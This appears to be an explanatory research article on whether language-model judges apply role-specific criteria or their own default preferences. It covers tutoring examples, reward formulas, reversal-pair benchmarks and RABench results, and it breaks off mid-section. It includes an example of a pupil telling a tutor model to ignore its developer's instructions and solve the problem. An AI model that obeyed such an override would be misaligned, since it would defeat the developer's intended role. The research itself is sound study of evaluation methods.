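# Do AI judges follow the role- and context-specific criteria they are given, or their own default preferences?

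## What a generative judge is and what it is asked to do with a role's criteria

A generative judge is a language model that assesses the answers of other language models. It reads a request, one or more answers and usually some criteria for a good answer, then writes an assessment in prose and gives a score or names a winner. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests have no answer key that a simple program could use to check the reply. They use the verdicts to compare finished models and to train new ones. When answers have to suit a particular role, such as a tutor's or a clinician's, both uses raise the question of whether the verdict changes with the stated criteria or whether the judge applies a general idea of a helpful, safe answer instead.

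*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges, and it described three ways to set them up. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. On ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In one verdict on two replies about how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, GPT-4 faulted the first for repeating itself and preferred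 the second, which gave three clear examples, as more "helpful, relevant, and detailed".

A reward model is any model whose scores developers use to train another model, and a generative judge can serve as one. The older and still standard kind produces a score without writing any text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers build it by adding one small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal representation of a request *x* and an answer *y* into a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). They train it on pairs of answers in which people chose one over the other. Across the dataset, training raises the probability the model assigns to people preferring the chosen answer, σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_chosen) − *r*(*x*, *y*_rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting criteria are implicit in the model's learned parameters,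 so nobody can read them directly.

The judges discussed here take a principle in plain language as an additional input. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, write the scoring function as *S*(*P*, *Q*, *X*), where *P* is the principle, *Q* is the request and *X* is the answer. If *P* changes, the score of the same answer should change too. The distinction between these judges and number-only models is not sharp, since a number-only model can also read a description of the situation along with the request, but it produces no written assessment to inspect.

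### The homework example

An example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, part of the company's first public statement, in 2024, of how its models should behave, shows what *P* can do. A ninth-grade algebra pupil has to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints, one step at a time, without the solution. The pupil tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem.

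Suppose a judge has to compare two replies to a pupil who is working out the dimensions of a garden. In answer A, *w* is the width, the equation *w*(*w* + 3) = 40 is rearranged and factored into (*w* + 8)(*w* − 5) = 0, and the garden is 5 metres wide and 8 metres long. Answer B contains only a suggestion to call the width *w* and a question about how the pupil would then write the length and the area.

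Reply A is better by a general standard of helpfulness, because the pupil asked for the answer and A gives it correctly, with the working, but reply B is better by a tutor's criteria. If the request came instead from a fellow teacher checking an answer key before class, A would be the better of the same two replies, and B would be slightly insulting.

Criteria like these, which apply because of a role or relationship, are called role-specific criteria. A judge's default preference is the verdict it gives without any special criteria. The tutor's case is a conflict case because the criteria and the default lead to different winners. In the colleague's case they lead to the same winner, so a judge that ignored its instructions would still get it right. Tests of judges therefore use the same two answers under opposed criteria.

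Research on teaching supports the tutor's preference for B. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) draws four principles from that research. A tutor should state nothing false, guide the pupil instead of giving the answer away, let the pupil correct a mistake first, and avoid overloading the pupil with information. The paper also found that skill at solving problems carries over poorly to teaching. One model specialised in mathematics solved 88% of a set of word problems, but the paper's own reward model, trained to recognise good teaching, scored that model's replies above those of human teachers only 6% of the time.

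Nor do a tutor's criteria boil down to "never give the answer". Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had four annotators compare tutors' replies and then settle on a ranking of what mattered. Factual accuracy came first, then identifying the mistake, then step-by-step guidance; withholding the final answer came fifth of six. The annotators also preferred the full solution where the conversation showed that hints had failed. A pupil who has already worked through several hints and got nowhere should therefore push a faithful judge back towards A. (The annotators had backgrounds in computer science and language processing, so the ranking is not the teaching profession's own code.)

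### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert reduces the update to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and the gradient term is the direction of change that makes answer *a* to request *s* more probable. Ψ measures how good the answer was, using the judge's verdict. Training makes the answer more probable if Ψ is positive and less probable if it is negative. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same request, and Ψ depends on how each one scored relative to the others. A judge that consistently scores full solutions above hints will therefore train the model to give full solutions.

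Developers can also use verdicts as training data. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model reads a written principle and picks the better of two answers, and developers then use those picks as preference data.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, put a tutor's criteria into the reward directly. A small language model played the tutor and another played the pupil. After each conversation the researchers computed

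*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) · λ

The first term, *r*_sol, is the share of the simulated pupil's subsequent attempts that reach the right answer. The second, *r*_ped, is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any judge rejects it. The judges worked from two prompts, one about leaking the answer and one about whether the tutor gave constructive support. The researchers chose λ, the penalty for a rejection. Suppose a tutor who hands over solutions leaves the pupil with a 90% success rate and one who hints leaves 60%. With λ = 0, the tutor who hands over solutions scores 0.9 and the one who hints scores 0.6. With λ = 1, the judges' rejection lowers the 0.9 to −0.1, and the tutor who hints still scores 0.6.

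As the arithmetic suggests, training with λ = 0 raised the share of conversations in which the tutor model gave away the solution from 29.3% to 89.5%, while training with λ = 1.5 lowered it to 5.4%. The pupil's improvement in solving the problems was smaller with λ = 1.5, at 21.2 percentage points compared with 36.2 with λ = 0. Another language model judged the leakage, so those figures include any errors it made, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to grading error. The penalty works only if the judges apply the tutor's standard. If they accepted full solutions as helpful, the tutor would not be penalized for giving them away.

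OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says it is common to have a separate judge assign training rewards, but warns that judges are fallible. For that project, OpenAI built tasks that a short script could grade, but much of what a tutor does can't be graded by a script. Lambert's rule of thumb explains why a judge's fallibility matters. He says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. If one annotator misreads the tutoring guidelines, other annotators may cancel the error, but a judge that leans towards complete answers will lean the same way in every batch.

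### Where the default preference comes from

A judge's default preferences come partly from its training. Zheng and colleagues thought models such as GPT-4 suitable as judges because developers had often already trained them on human feedback, so their verdicts would resemble those of people in general. This training suits a judge to grading a general chatbot, but it also gives the judge general preferences. Yu and colleagues point out that most preference datasets record which answer won but not why. A model trained on them has to infer the reason, and may learn a proxy such as length.

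In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to the question annotators face. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Most preferences between answers are non-basic. The better reply to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and an annotator who does not know has to guess. Agreement between annotators can be as low as about 65%. Training on such choices can make the model apply the guesses as if they held in all circumstances. An annotator who saw the garden problem with no mention of a pupil could reasonably choose A.

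Standard judging prompts have the same effect. The best-known early one, written by Zheng and colleagues for their 2023 MT-Bench test, told the judge to choose the assistant that better followed the user's instructions and answered the user's question. It listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. It also told the judge to disregard the order, length and names of the answers, and to explain itself before giving a verdict. The prompt had no place to state who the user was or what the assistant was there to do, so under that wording the pupil is a user with an instruction, which A follows.

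Later prompts draw finer distinctions, but not in a way that helps the tutor. One in *J-Zero* (2026) has the judge sort each question by domain and then apply that domain's main criterion, with no ties allowed. For mathematics, the main criterion is whether the final answer is correct. B contains no final answer, so it would presumably lose whether or not the pupil should be given one. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes the more general problem that helpfulness can conflict with teaching values such as guiding a pupil gradually.

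Judges differ in their default preferences. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* and found that they mostly agreed on which answer had more of a quality such as specificity, but weighted such qualities differently in their final choice. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another put empathy above correctness.

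### The forms that supplied criteria take

Supplied criteria are the standards in the judge's prompt, and they vary in how much they leave the judge to work out. A rubric is the most explicit form, a list of items that the judge can check one at a time. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to a museum curator, with each item marked as a hard rule or a looser principle. For tutoring, *PEARL* (2026) uses a generative reward model with eight dimensions, including accuracy, control of answer leakage, Socratic guidance and emotional support.

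A principle is a general statement in a sentence or two, such as "prefer replies that lead the pupil to the next step". Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. A policy assigns a verdict to each kind of case. A tutoring policy, for example, might permit worked examples and forbid solutions to assigned homework. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave judges safety policies in which a request's category and severity together determined whether it counted as safe.

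A persona describes a person but leaves the standards implicit. For example, the judge may be told to assess as an experienced maths teacher would, or on behalf of a fourteen-year-old who is behind in algebra. A description of the deployment is often vaguer still, such as that the assistant runs on a school's homework site. In an example from Pitis and colleagues, a user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One version of the context states the criterion that the essay should include verified nutritional facts. Another describes a high-school student writing for a nutrition class, and the judge has to derive the criterion from that.

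Applying a criterion, whatever its form, takes more than one step. Alloula and colleagues separate recognising what is in the text from applying the policy to it. A judge could fail on the garden problem by not noticing that a "hint" gives the answer away, or by noticing and preferring it regardless. When several criteria bear on the case, the judge also needs a trade-off rule that states which criterion prevails or how much each one counts. Petukhova and Kochmar show that when earlier work added up eight teaching qualities with equal weight, a reply that told the pupil clearly what to do next could tie with one that was merely more encouraging. Their own provisional scheme gave guidance a weight of 1.0 and tone a weight of 0.05.

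A judge needs role-specific criteria because the same answer can be good from one role and bad from another. For example, withholding a solution is helpful from a tutor but obstructive from a colleague. A reward model that sees only the request and the answers has to rank them the same way for both roles. Developers could train a separate reward model for each role, but Yu and colleagues note that this means collecting new preference data each time. A single judge would be cheaper, provided its verdicts change with the criteria it is given.

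Researchers disagree about how far judges can follow the criteria they are given. Yu and colleagues hold that a judge can take its criteria from the prompt, much as a chatbot takes instructions, and they trained RewardAnything to do so. Alloula and colleagues, who tested 13 judges, hold that judges usually follow their preferences from training when the stated policy departs from them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in the criteria. If a rubric has no rule for trade-offs, a judge may still pick a winner without stating the premise it needed to do so, which the paper calls "silent value completion".

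## How a test tells following from coincidental agreement

The usual check on a judge is to count how often its verdicts match labels fixed in advance. A high count can mean that the judge applied the criteria, but it can also mean that the criteria and the judge's default preference mostly favoured the same answers, as in the colleague's version of the garden problem.

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, including 150 conflict cases, where the criteria and the judge's own preferences favor different answers. Suppose also that the judge never misreads an answer. If it ignores the criteria, it gets only the 850 ordinary cases right and scores 85%. If it follows the criteria in a third of the conflict cases, it gets 50 more right and scores 90%. If it always follows them, it scores 100%. The judge that scores 90% ignored the criteria in two-thirds of the conflict cases, though its score suggests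 only occasional lapses.

For such a judge,

accuracy = (1 − *c*) + *c* · *f*

where *c* is the share of conflict cases in the test and *f* is the share of conflicts in which the judge obeys. Nobody can work out *f* from the accuracy without knowing *c*. If only 5% of the cases were conflicts, a judge that ignored every criterion would score 95%.

### Counting the verdicts that change

A more direct approach is to run the judge twice on the same cases, first without the criteria and then with them, and count the verdicts that change. The flip rate is the share of all verdicts that change. The required-flip rate is the share that change among only the verdicts that should, which here are those in the 150 conflict cases.

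| Judge | Accuracy with criteria | Flip rate | Required-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the criteria | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Obeys in a third of conflicts | 90% | 5% | 33% |
| Always obeys | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Changes 15% of its verdicts at random | 74.5% | 15% | 15% |

The random judge has the same flip rate as the perfectly obedient one. But on average, only 22 or 23 of its 150 changes would fall on conflict cases, and the rest would make correct verdicts wrong. A flip rate alone therefore can't show whether verdicts changed where the criteria required it.

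Higher accuracy with more context also doesn't show that a judge is following that context. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models a user's past choices between answers and asked them to predict that user's next choice. On one dataset, this raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it showed the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed, on average across datasets and models. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their method, which writes the labelled choices into a small part of the model's weights, raised the figure to 78%. They call this measure a flip rate, but it is closer to a required-flip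 rate because it counts only correct predictions that the reversal should overturn. The models had at most about a billion parameters and saw examples instead of written criteria, so the 14% is not an estimate for a large judge with a rubric.

### A benchmark with almost no conflicts

Preference Bench shows how close *c* can come to zero in a test built around criteria. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside a family of open judges trained to assess answers by whatever criterion the user supplies. It has 200 prompts, 200 criteria and 2,000 pairs of answers. Each prompt comes with five answers, graded from 1 to 5 under one criterion. Each pair contains two of the five, and the correct choice is the one with the higher grade. The benchmark never repeats a pair under a reversed criterion, so a judge never has to reverse its choice. An answer that earns a 5 for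 empathy, for example, is also likely to be better in most other ways than one that earns a 2.

When Pitis and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus-2 on the pairs in Preference Bench, it agreed with 95.0% of the labels without the criterion and 95.1% with it. Prometheus-2 had trained on similar data, so it could have learned which answers tend to win. But models without that training still agreed with between 80% and 92% of the labels when they weren't shown the criterion, and none gained more than about two percentage points from seeing it. Preference Bench can still measure whether a judge tells better answers from worse ones, but not whether the criterion affected its verdict.

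Some training data also excludes conflict cases by design. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, score every answer twice, with a judge that sees the criterion and a judge that does not, and keep a pair only if both scores favour the same answer. They reasonably want pairs in which meeting a criterion makes the answer better overall, so that a model trained on them learns that quality rather than, for example, length. But if the criterion were "do not give the solution away" and the judge without it preferred the full solution to the garden problem, the filter would remove the pair.

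### The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets

A reversal pair presents the same two answers under two contexts that call for opposite winners, so a judge that ignores the context and picks the same answer both times must get one wrong. Pitis and colleagues introduced this test in 2024 with their Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets. They write that when they began, no open dataset made the preferred answer depend strongly on context.

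They started from the prompts in UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and kept 42,000 that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories from a list of 40 that ranged from factual accuracy to entertainment value, and wrote two specific criteria. It then wrote two answers, each meant to win under a different criterion. Both answers had to be good, and both criteria had to be ones a fair number of people might hold. For the essay on pineapple pizza, one criterion is about verified nutritional facts and the other is about the economic impact on the food industry.

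GPT-4 Turbo then checked each sample against the requirements, using another prompt that warned that most proposals were invalid, and about 32,000 samples remained. Next, it wrote the scenarios version, in which a situation of up to 100 words implies the criterion without stating it. In one pair, a pupil in a nutrition class is matched with someone preparing for a business studies competition. Another round of filtering removed every pair in which either half failed, leaving 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts shared between the two sets.

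The researchers checked 100 items from each version without seeing the labels and with the order of answers and contexts shuffled. They agreed with the label on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items. The samples were small (the 95% confidence intervals run from about 94% to 100% and from 91% to 99%), and the researchers were checking data they had designed. They also say they accepted rather easy items to avoid ambiguous ones.

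Every model scored close to 0.50 without context. This is by design, because any fixed verdict is right under only one of the two contexts. The table compares this with Preference Bench.

| Model | Preference Bench, without → with criterion | Reversal pairs, no context | With criteria | With scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 → 0.860 | 0.50 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.916 → 0.929 | 0.52 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
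| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.950 → 0.951 | 0.50 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 0.894 → 0.915 | 0.51 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| The same Mistral model, fine-tuned on reversal pairs | 0.913 → 0.919 | 0.51 | 0.985 | 0.962 |

Prometheus-2 had the best score on Preference Bench, but on the reversal pairs it beat only the two Llama models without instruction training. A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark of custom criteria while making limited use of those criteria.

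Accuracy on reversal pairs also overstates how well a judge follows context, because a judge that never changes its verdict still scores 50%. If *a* is the accuracy over both contexts, then 2*a* − 1 is the share of pairs in which the verdict flips the right way, minus the share in which it flips the wrong way. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.901 becomes about 0.80, and its 0.748 on scenarios becomes about 0.50. The shortfall may not all come from a rigid default, since GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10, without writing out any reasoning first, and the researchers broke ties at random.

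The fine-tuned model, a reward model that outputs only a number, was trained on one context from each of the 10,167 training pairs in both versions, plus 13,333 ordinary preference examples. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so a fairer test of what the model learned is Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built from answers to the same request under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Fine-tuning raised accuracy on that benchmark from 0.679 to 0.787.

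Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set. Its score rose to 0.976 on Preference Bench but only from 0.749 to 0.798 on the reversal scenarios, and it fell to 0.641 on Multifaceted Bench. Training on criteria that rarely change which response wins seems to transfer poorly to other tests.

The reversal pairs require a judge to look at a different quality, but they seldom require it to prefer an answer that it would normally mark down. The tutor's garden problem does require that. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo called for independent criteria and ruled out direct opposites, such as concise and detailed. Both answers also had to be good by ordinary standards. High accuracy on these pairs therefore shows that a judge uses its context, but it is weaker evidence that the context would override a strong default.

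### Applying the context and inferring it

Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that separates two ways a judge can go wrong. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, positive if A is better, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate. The true context is *c*, and the context the judge has inferred is *ĉ*. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_*c* − Δ̂_*c*| + |Δ̂_*c* − Δ̂_*ĉ*|

The left side is the judge's total error. The term |Δ_*c* − Δ̂_*c*| is the judge's error when it has the true context but applies it wrongly. The term |Δ̂_*c* − Δ̂_*ĉ*| is how much its estimate shifts because it inferred the wrong context. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Δ̂_*c* inside the left side and applying the triangle inequality (the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values).

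Suppose that in the garden problem, B is 2 points better than A for a pupil, so the true difference (A minus B) is −2. A judge told that it is assessing a tutor estimates −1.5. Without that information, the judge treats the pupil as a colleague and estimates +2. This second estimate is off by 4 points, 0.5 from applying the tutor's criteria too weakly and 3.5 from mistaking who is asking.

If several contexts are possible, the bound on the total error becomes

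Σ_*z* *p*(*z* | *x*) |Δ_*z* − Δ̂_*z*| + Σ_*z* |Δ̂_*z*| |*p*(*z* | *x*) − *p̂*(*z* | *x*)|

where *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability of context *z* given request *x*, and *p̂* is the judge's estimate of it. Application errors count for more in likely contexts. A wrong guess about the context costs little if the judge sees hardly any difference between the answers.

The criteria version of the datasets mainly tests application, since the judge receives the criterion. In the scenarios version, the judge must also infer what matters from a described situation. This added step probably explains most of GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 0.901 to 0.748 on the same answers, though a few scenarios may also point less clearly to a winner. A judge that ignores context has no inference error under this definition, because its estimate is the same in every context, so all of its error counts as misapplication.

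The more a context states, the less the judge has to work out, but the harder the context is to infer. A context that named the better answer would leave the judge no criteria to apply, but inferring that context would be as hard as writing the answer. A general profile of a user can serve for every request but leaves more to work out each time. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.803 on labels that GPT-4 Turbo produced from five such profiles.

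### Nonsense criteria and requests for bad answers

Two further tests in the same paper used contexts that conflict with a strong default preference. Pitis and colleagues took pairs of answers from Preference Bench and from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and added one of two instructions. The nonsense instruction described a game in which answers should make no sense and ratings should be random, so a judge that followed it would agree with the original labels half the time. The negative instruction was a request for examples of bad answers, with poor answers to be rated higher, so a judge that followed it would mostly disagree with the labels.

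Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters hardly reacted when told to prefer bad answers: it agreed with 86.5% of the Preference Bench labels, compared with 88.3% without any context. GPT-4 Turbo handled the nonsense instruction almost perfectly, agreeing with 49.8% of the labels on Chatbot Arena and 49.3% on Preference Bench, where the ideal was 50%. When told to prefer bad answers, it still agreed with 39.3% and 30.9% of the labels, respectively. If it had fully reversed the verdicts it gave without context, it would have agreed with only about 28% and 15%.

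Under the negative instruction, the fine-tuned model scored 0.293 on Preference Bench and 0.518 on Chatbot Arena, so training on reasonable reversals had not taught it to reverse everything. No tutor or clinician would give such artificial instructions, but they show that a judge can fail to follow even a blunt instruction, which the gentler reversal pairs could not have shown.

### What newer judges do

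The 2024 figures come from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which are now old models. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, have since used the reversal pairs to train reward models. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, ran a comparable test on stronger judges, using 10,794 human comparisons of chatbot answers to creative and everyday requests. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o proposed criteria that would favor one answer and criteria that would favor the other.

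GPT-4.1 named the right winner in 95.7% of cases when the criteria matched the original voter's choice and in 89.3% when they called for the other answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.1% and 83.3%. Both halves of the test use the same pairs, so GPT-4.1's required-flip rate, the share of pairs it got right both ways, must be between 85% and 89%. Gemini's is between 78% and 83%. Without criteria, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the voter's answer 59.5% of the time and the other answer 40.5% of the time.

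These judges followed the criteria most of the time, but did worse when the criteria went against the crowd's preferences. Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges have internalised those preferences. Another explanation is that GPT-4o had to invent reasons to prefer the losing answer, and some may have been poor. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on such criteria scored 97.0% and 97.5%, so the reversed winner could nearly always be identified from the text. However, that model had learned from criteria that GPT-4o wrote in the same way.

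The judges were also less reliable when the criteria were mixed. GPT-4.1's score fell from 89.3% to 72.1% when a minority of the reversed criteria were replaced with ones that favoured the other answer. Both judges date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them.

### Why a verdict may fail to flip

Suppose a judge prefers the full solution A under both the colleague's criteria and the tutor's. It may be following its default preference. But it may also have misread the hint or favoured A for its position in the prompt, or the tutor's criteria may not have called for B. A test needs a separate control for each of these possibilities.

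A test designer can mistakenly write a criterion that favours the wrong answer. "Show the pupil how to proceed", for example, might well favour A, which sets out all of its working. To catch such mistakes, people can read the criterion and both answers and name the winner before a judge does, as in the check on 100 items above. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used manual inspection in the same way for reversed medical rubrics. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models adapt to a user's values and style, contains only pairs whose winner is recognisable every time given the right context. Even with the user's full context, the best of the models tested, which included GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached only 75%. Flawed criteria can hardly explain a gap of 25 points on pairs selected this way.

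To detect misreading, a tester can keep the tutor's criteria fixed and edit the answers. Adding the garden's dimensions, 5 metres by 8, to the hint in B gives away the solution, so B's score should drop. If the score stays the same, the judge probably missed the disclosure, and its earlier failure to change its verdict is poor evidence about its preferences. The tester can also ask the judge which reply contains the dimensions, without asking which is better.

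Position bias can look like a rigid default preference. If a judge always picks the first answer, its verdict never flips when the order is fixed, and flips about half the time, regardless of the criteria, when the order is random. Showing each pair in both orders controls for this. *Open Rubric System* (2026) counts a winner only if both verdicts agree and otherwise records a tie. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests both orders with each of three versions of the rubric to separate the effects of order and wording. Scoring each answer alone, as Pitis and colleagues did with every model except Prometheus-2, avoids the problem but produces ties.

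Random variation has to be measured too, because a judge can flip its verdict even when the criteria stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on a coding question. A test can control for this by repeating the same prompt and using the changes in verdict as a baseline, as *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does with a second pass by the same judge. The baseline can account for most of an apparent effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts when the rubric's wording changed, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing changed. The remaining difference of 1.1% was not statistically significant.

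A default preference pushes verdicts towards the answer that the judge preferred before it saw any criteria, whereas random variation should push them towards either answer, as should position bias if the order is balanced. A test therefore needs a run without criteria. Another control is to keep the task the same but remove the subject that triggers the default, as Alloula and colleagues did by relabelling a safety task as a neutral one. For the garden problem, a tester would collect verdicts with no criteria, with the tutor's criteria and with the colleague's, in both orders and with perhaps ten repetitions of each. That makes 60 verdicts on a single pair of answers, and testing edited versions of the hint would add more.

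## The view that judges can take their criteria from the prompt

Yu and colleagues argue, by analogy with chatbots that follow instructions, that strong general models already apply the criteria in their prompts and that developers can train smaller models to do the same.

In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 picked the right answer under both of two opposed criteria for at least 85% of pairs, which supports the claim about strong models. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added a one-sentence criterion to the standard judging prompt of a newer model, GPT-5.4, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. The judge's accuracy at picking the best of four answers rose from 71.7% to 74.7%, and by 12 points in mathematics. However, the criteria agreed with the labels, so the judge never had to prefer an answer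 it would normally mark down.

Evidence from models that write answers also supports the analogy with instructions. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained such models to follow principles supplied at the time of use. On principles kept out of training, a judge preferred the trained models' answers in up to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts. Writing to a principle differs from judging by one, but both require a model to work out what an unfamiliar principle implies for a particular request.

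### How Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything

RewardAnything, from June 2025, is the most direct attempt to teach this skill to a small judge. Yu and colleagues set aside 50 of their 200 handwritten principles for testing. The test used requests from RewardBench, an existing benchmark for reward models, without its answers or labels. Ten language models wrote new answers, each trying to follow a given principle.

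Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked the answers. An algorithm searched each model's ranking for the longest sequence of answers whose order at least three of the four models supported. Two people then checked the resulting rankings against the principles, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. These rankings make up RABench, which has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers.

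The training data came from the other 150 principles and a different set of requests. It contained about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, and humans did not check it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each ranking, the model read the principle, the request and all the answers. It then wrote out some reasoning, a score for each answer and an order from best to worst. Its reward was

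*r* = 0.15 *r*_f + 0.85 *r*_a

The format term, *r*_f, depends on whether the output has a valid structure, includes reasoning, scores all the answers and gives scores that match the ranking. The accuracy term, *r*_a, measures agreement with the four models' consensus and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the consensus scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping A and B brings a larger penalty than swapping B and C. The judge also gets partial credit for scores that are close, so it can learn even when it has not matched the consensus exactly.

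The judge's standing instructions also include a trade-off rule, under which the principle takes priority over "typical general preferences" but the judge must not endorse harmful content.

One published example shows the judge applying this rule. The principle calls for gentle teasing, and the user wants the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 to a playful reply that advised against theft, 2 to a reply that opened playfully and then listed tools for the job, and 1 to a plain, humourless refusal. But its final ranking put the refusal above the reply with the tools, contradicting its scores on the pair where the principle conflicts most directly with ordinary caution.

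### What the RABench scores show

RABench accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a judge ranks correctly. The table includes variants of RewardAnything, each with one part of the method changed.

| Judge | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything (8B) | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, a number-only reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the base before training | 71.3% |
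| RewardAnything, trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| RewardAnything, without principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the small model for evaluations it had produced itself, raised its accuracy on principles it had not seen by more than 10 points, almost to GPT-4.1's level. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs, left it 9 points worse than the untrained base. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the examples.

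The 67.4% is harder to reconcile with their view. A judge that never saw a principle ordered two-thirds of the pairs correctly, compared with half on the reversal pairs of Pitis and colleagues. FsfairX, which was not trained to follow principles, did as well as the untrained Qwen3-8B. The way the researchers collected the answers probably explains much of this. They list models ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4.1, and every answer was an attempt to follow the principle. A stronger model will often write the better answer and also follow the principle more closely, so many of the pairs are probably not conflict cases.

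Even so, the principles made a difference. On RABench, RewardAnything scored 14.5 points higher than the version without principles, which missed 32.6% of the pairs. It must therefore have got at least 44% of those missed pairs right, and it could have got all of them right if it made new mistakes elsewhere. That range is too wide to serve as a required-flip rate, and some of the missed pairs would come from misreadings or bad labels rather than conflicts between a principle and the judge's default preference. The result therefore doesn't show how often the judge obeyed the principle when the two conflicted.

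The labels are a separate problem because they came from other models. GPT-4.1 helped produce the test labels, against which it scored 82.5%, and RewardAnything trained on labels from the same four models. If those models share a preference that distorts how they apply a principle, a judge with the same preference will be marked correct for the same mistake. Gemini was also on the panel but scored 72.8%, so membership did not guarantee a high score. The consensus may also cover only part of a ranking, because the published algorithm puts any answers outside the agreed sequence at the end and takes all the scores from one model.

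Yu and colleagues can reply that people checked every item in the test. The two annotators agreed in 89% of cases, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.57. But the annotators judged whether a finished ranking was acceptable, and approving a plausible ranking is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

### A principle that overrides the preference for length

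RM-Bench, an older benchmark, is a better test of conflict. Its hard pairs set a correct, concise answer against an incorrect one that is longer and more elaborately formatted. Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length.

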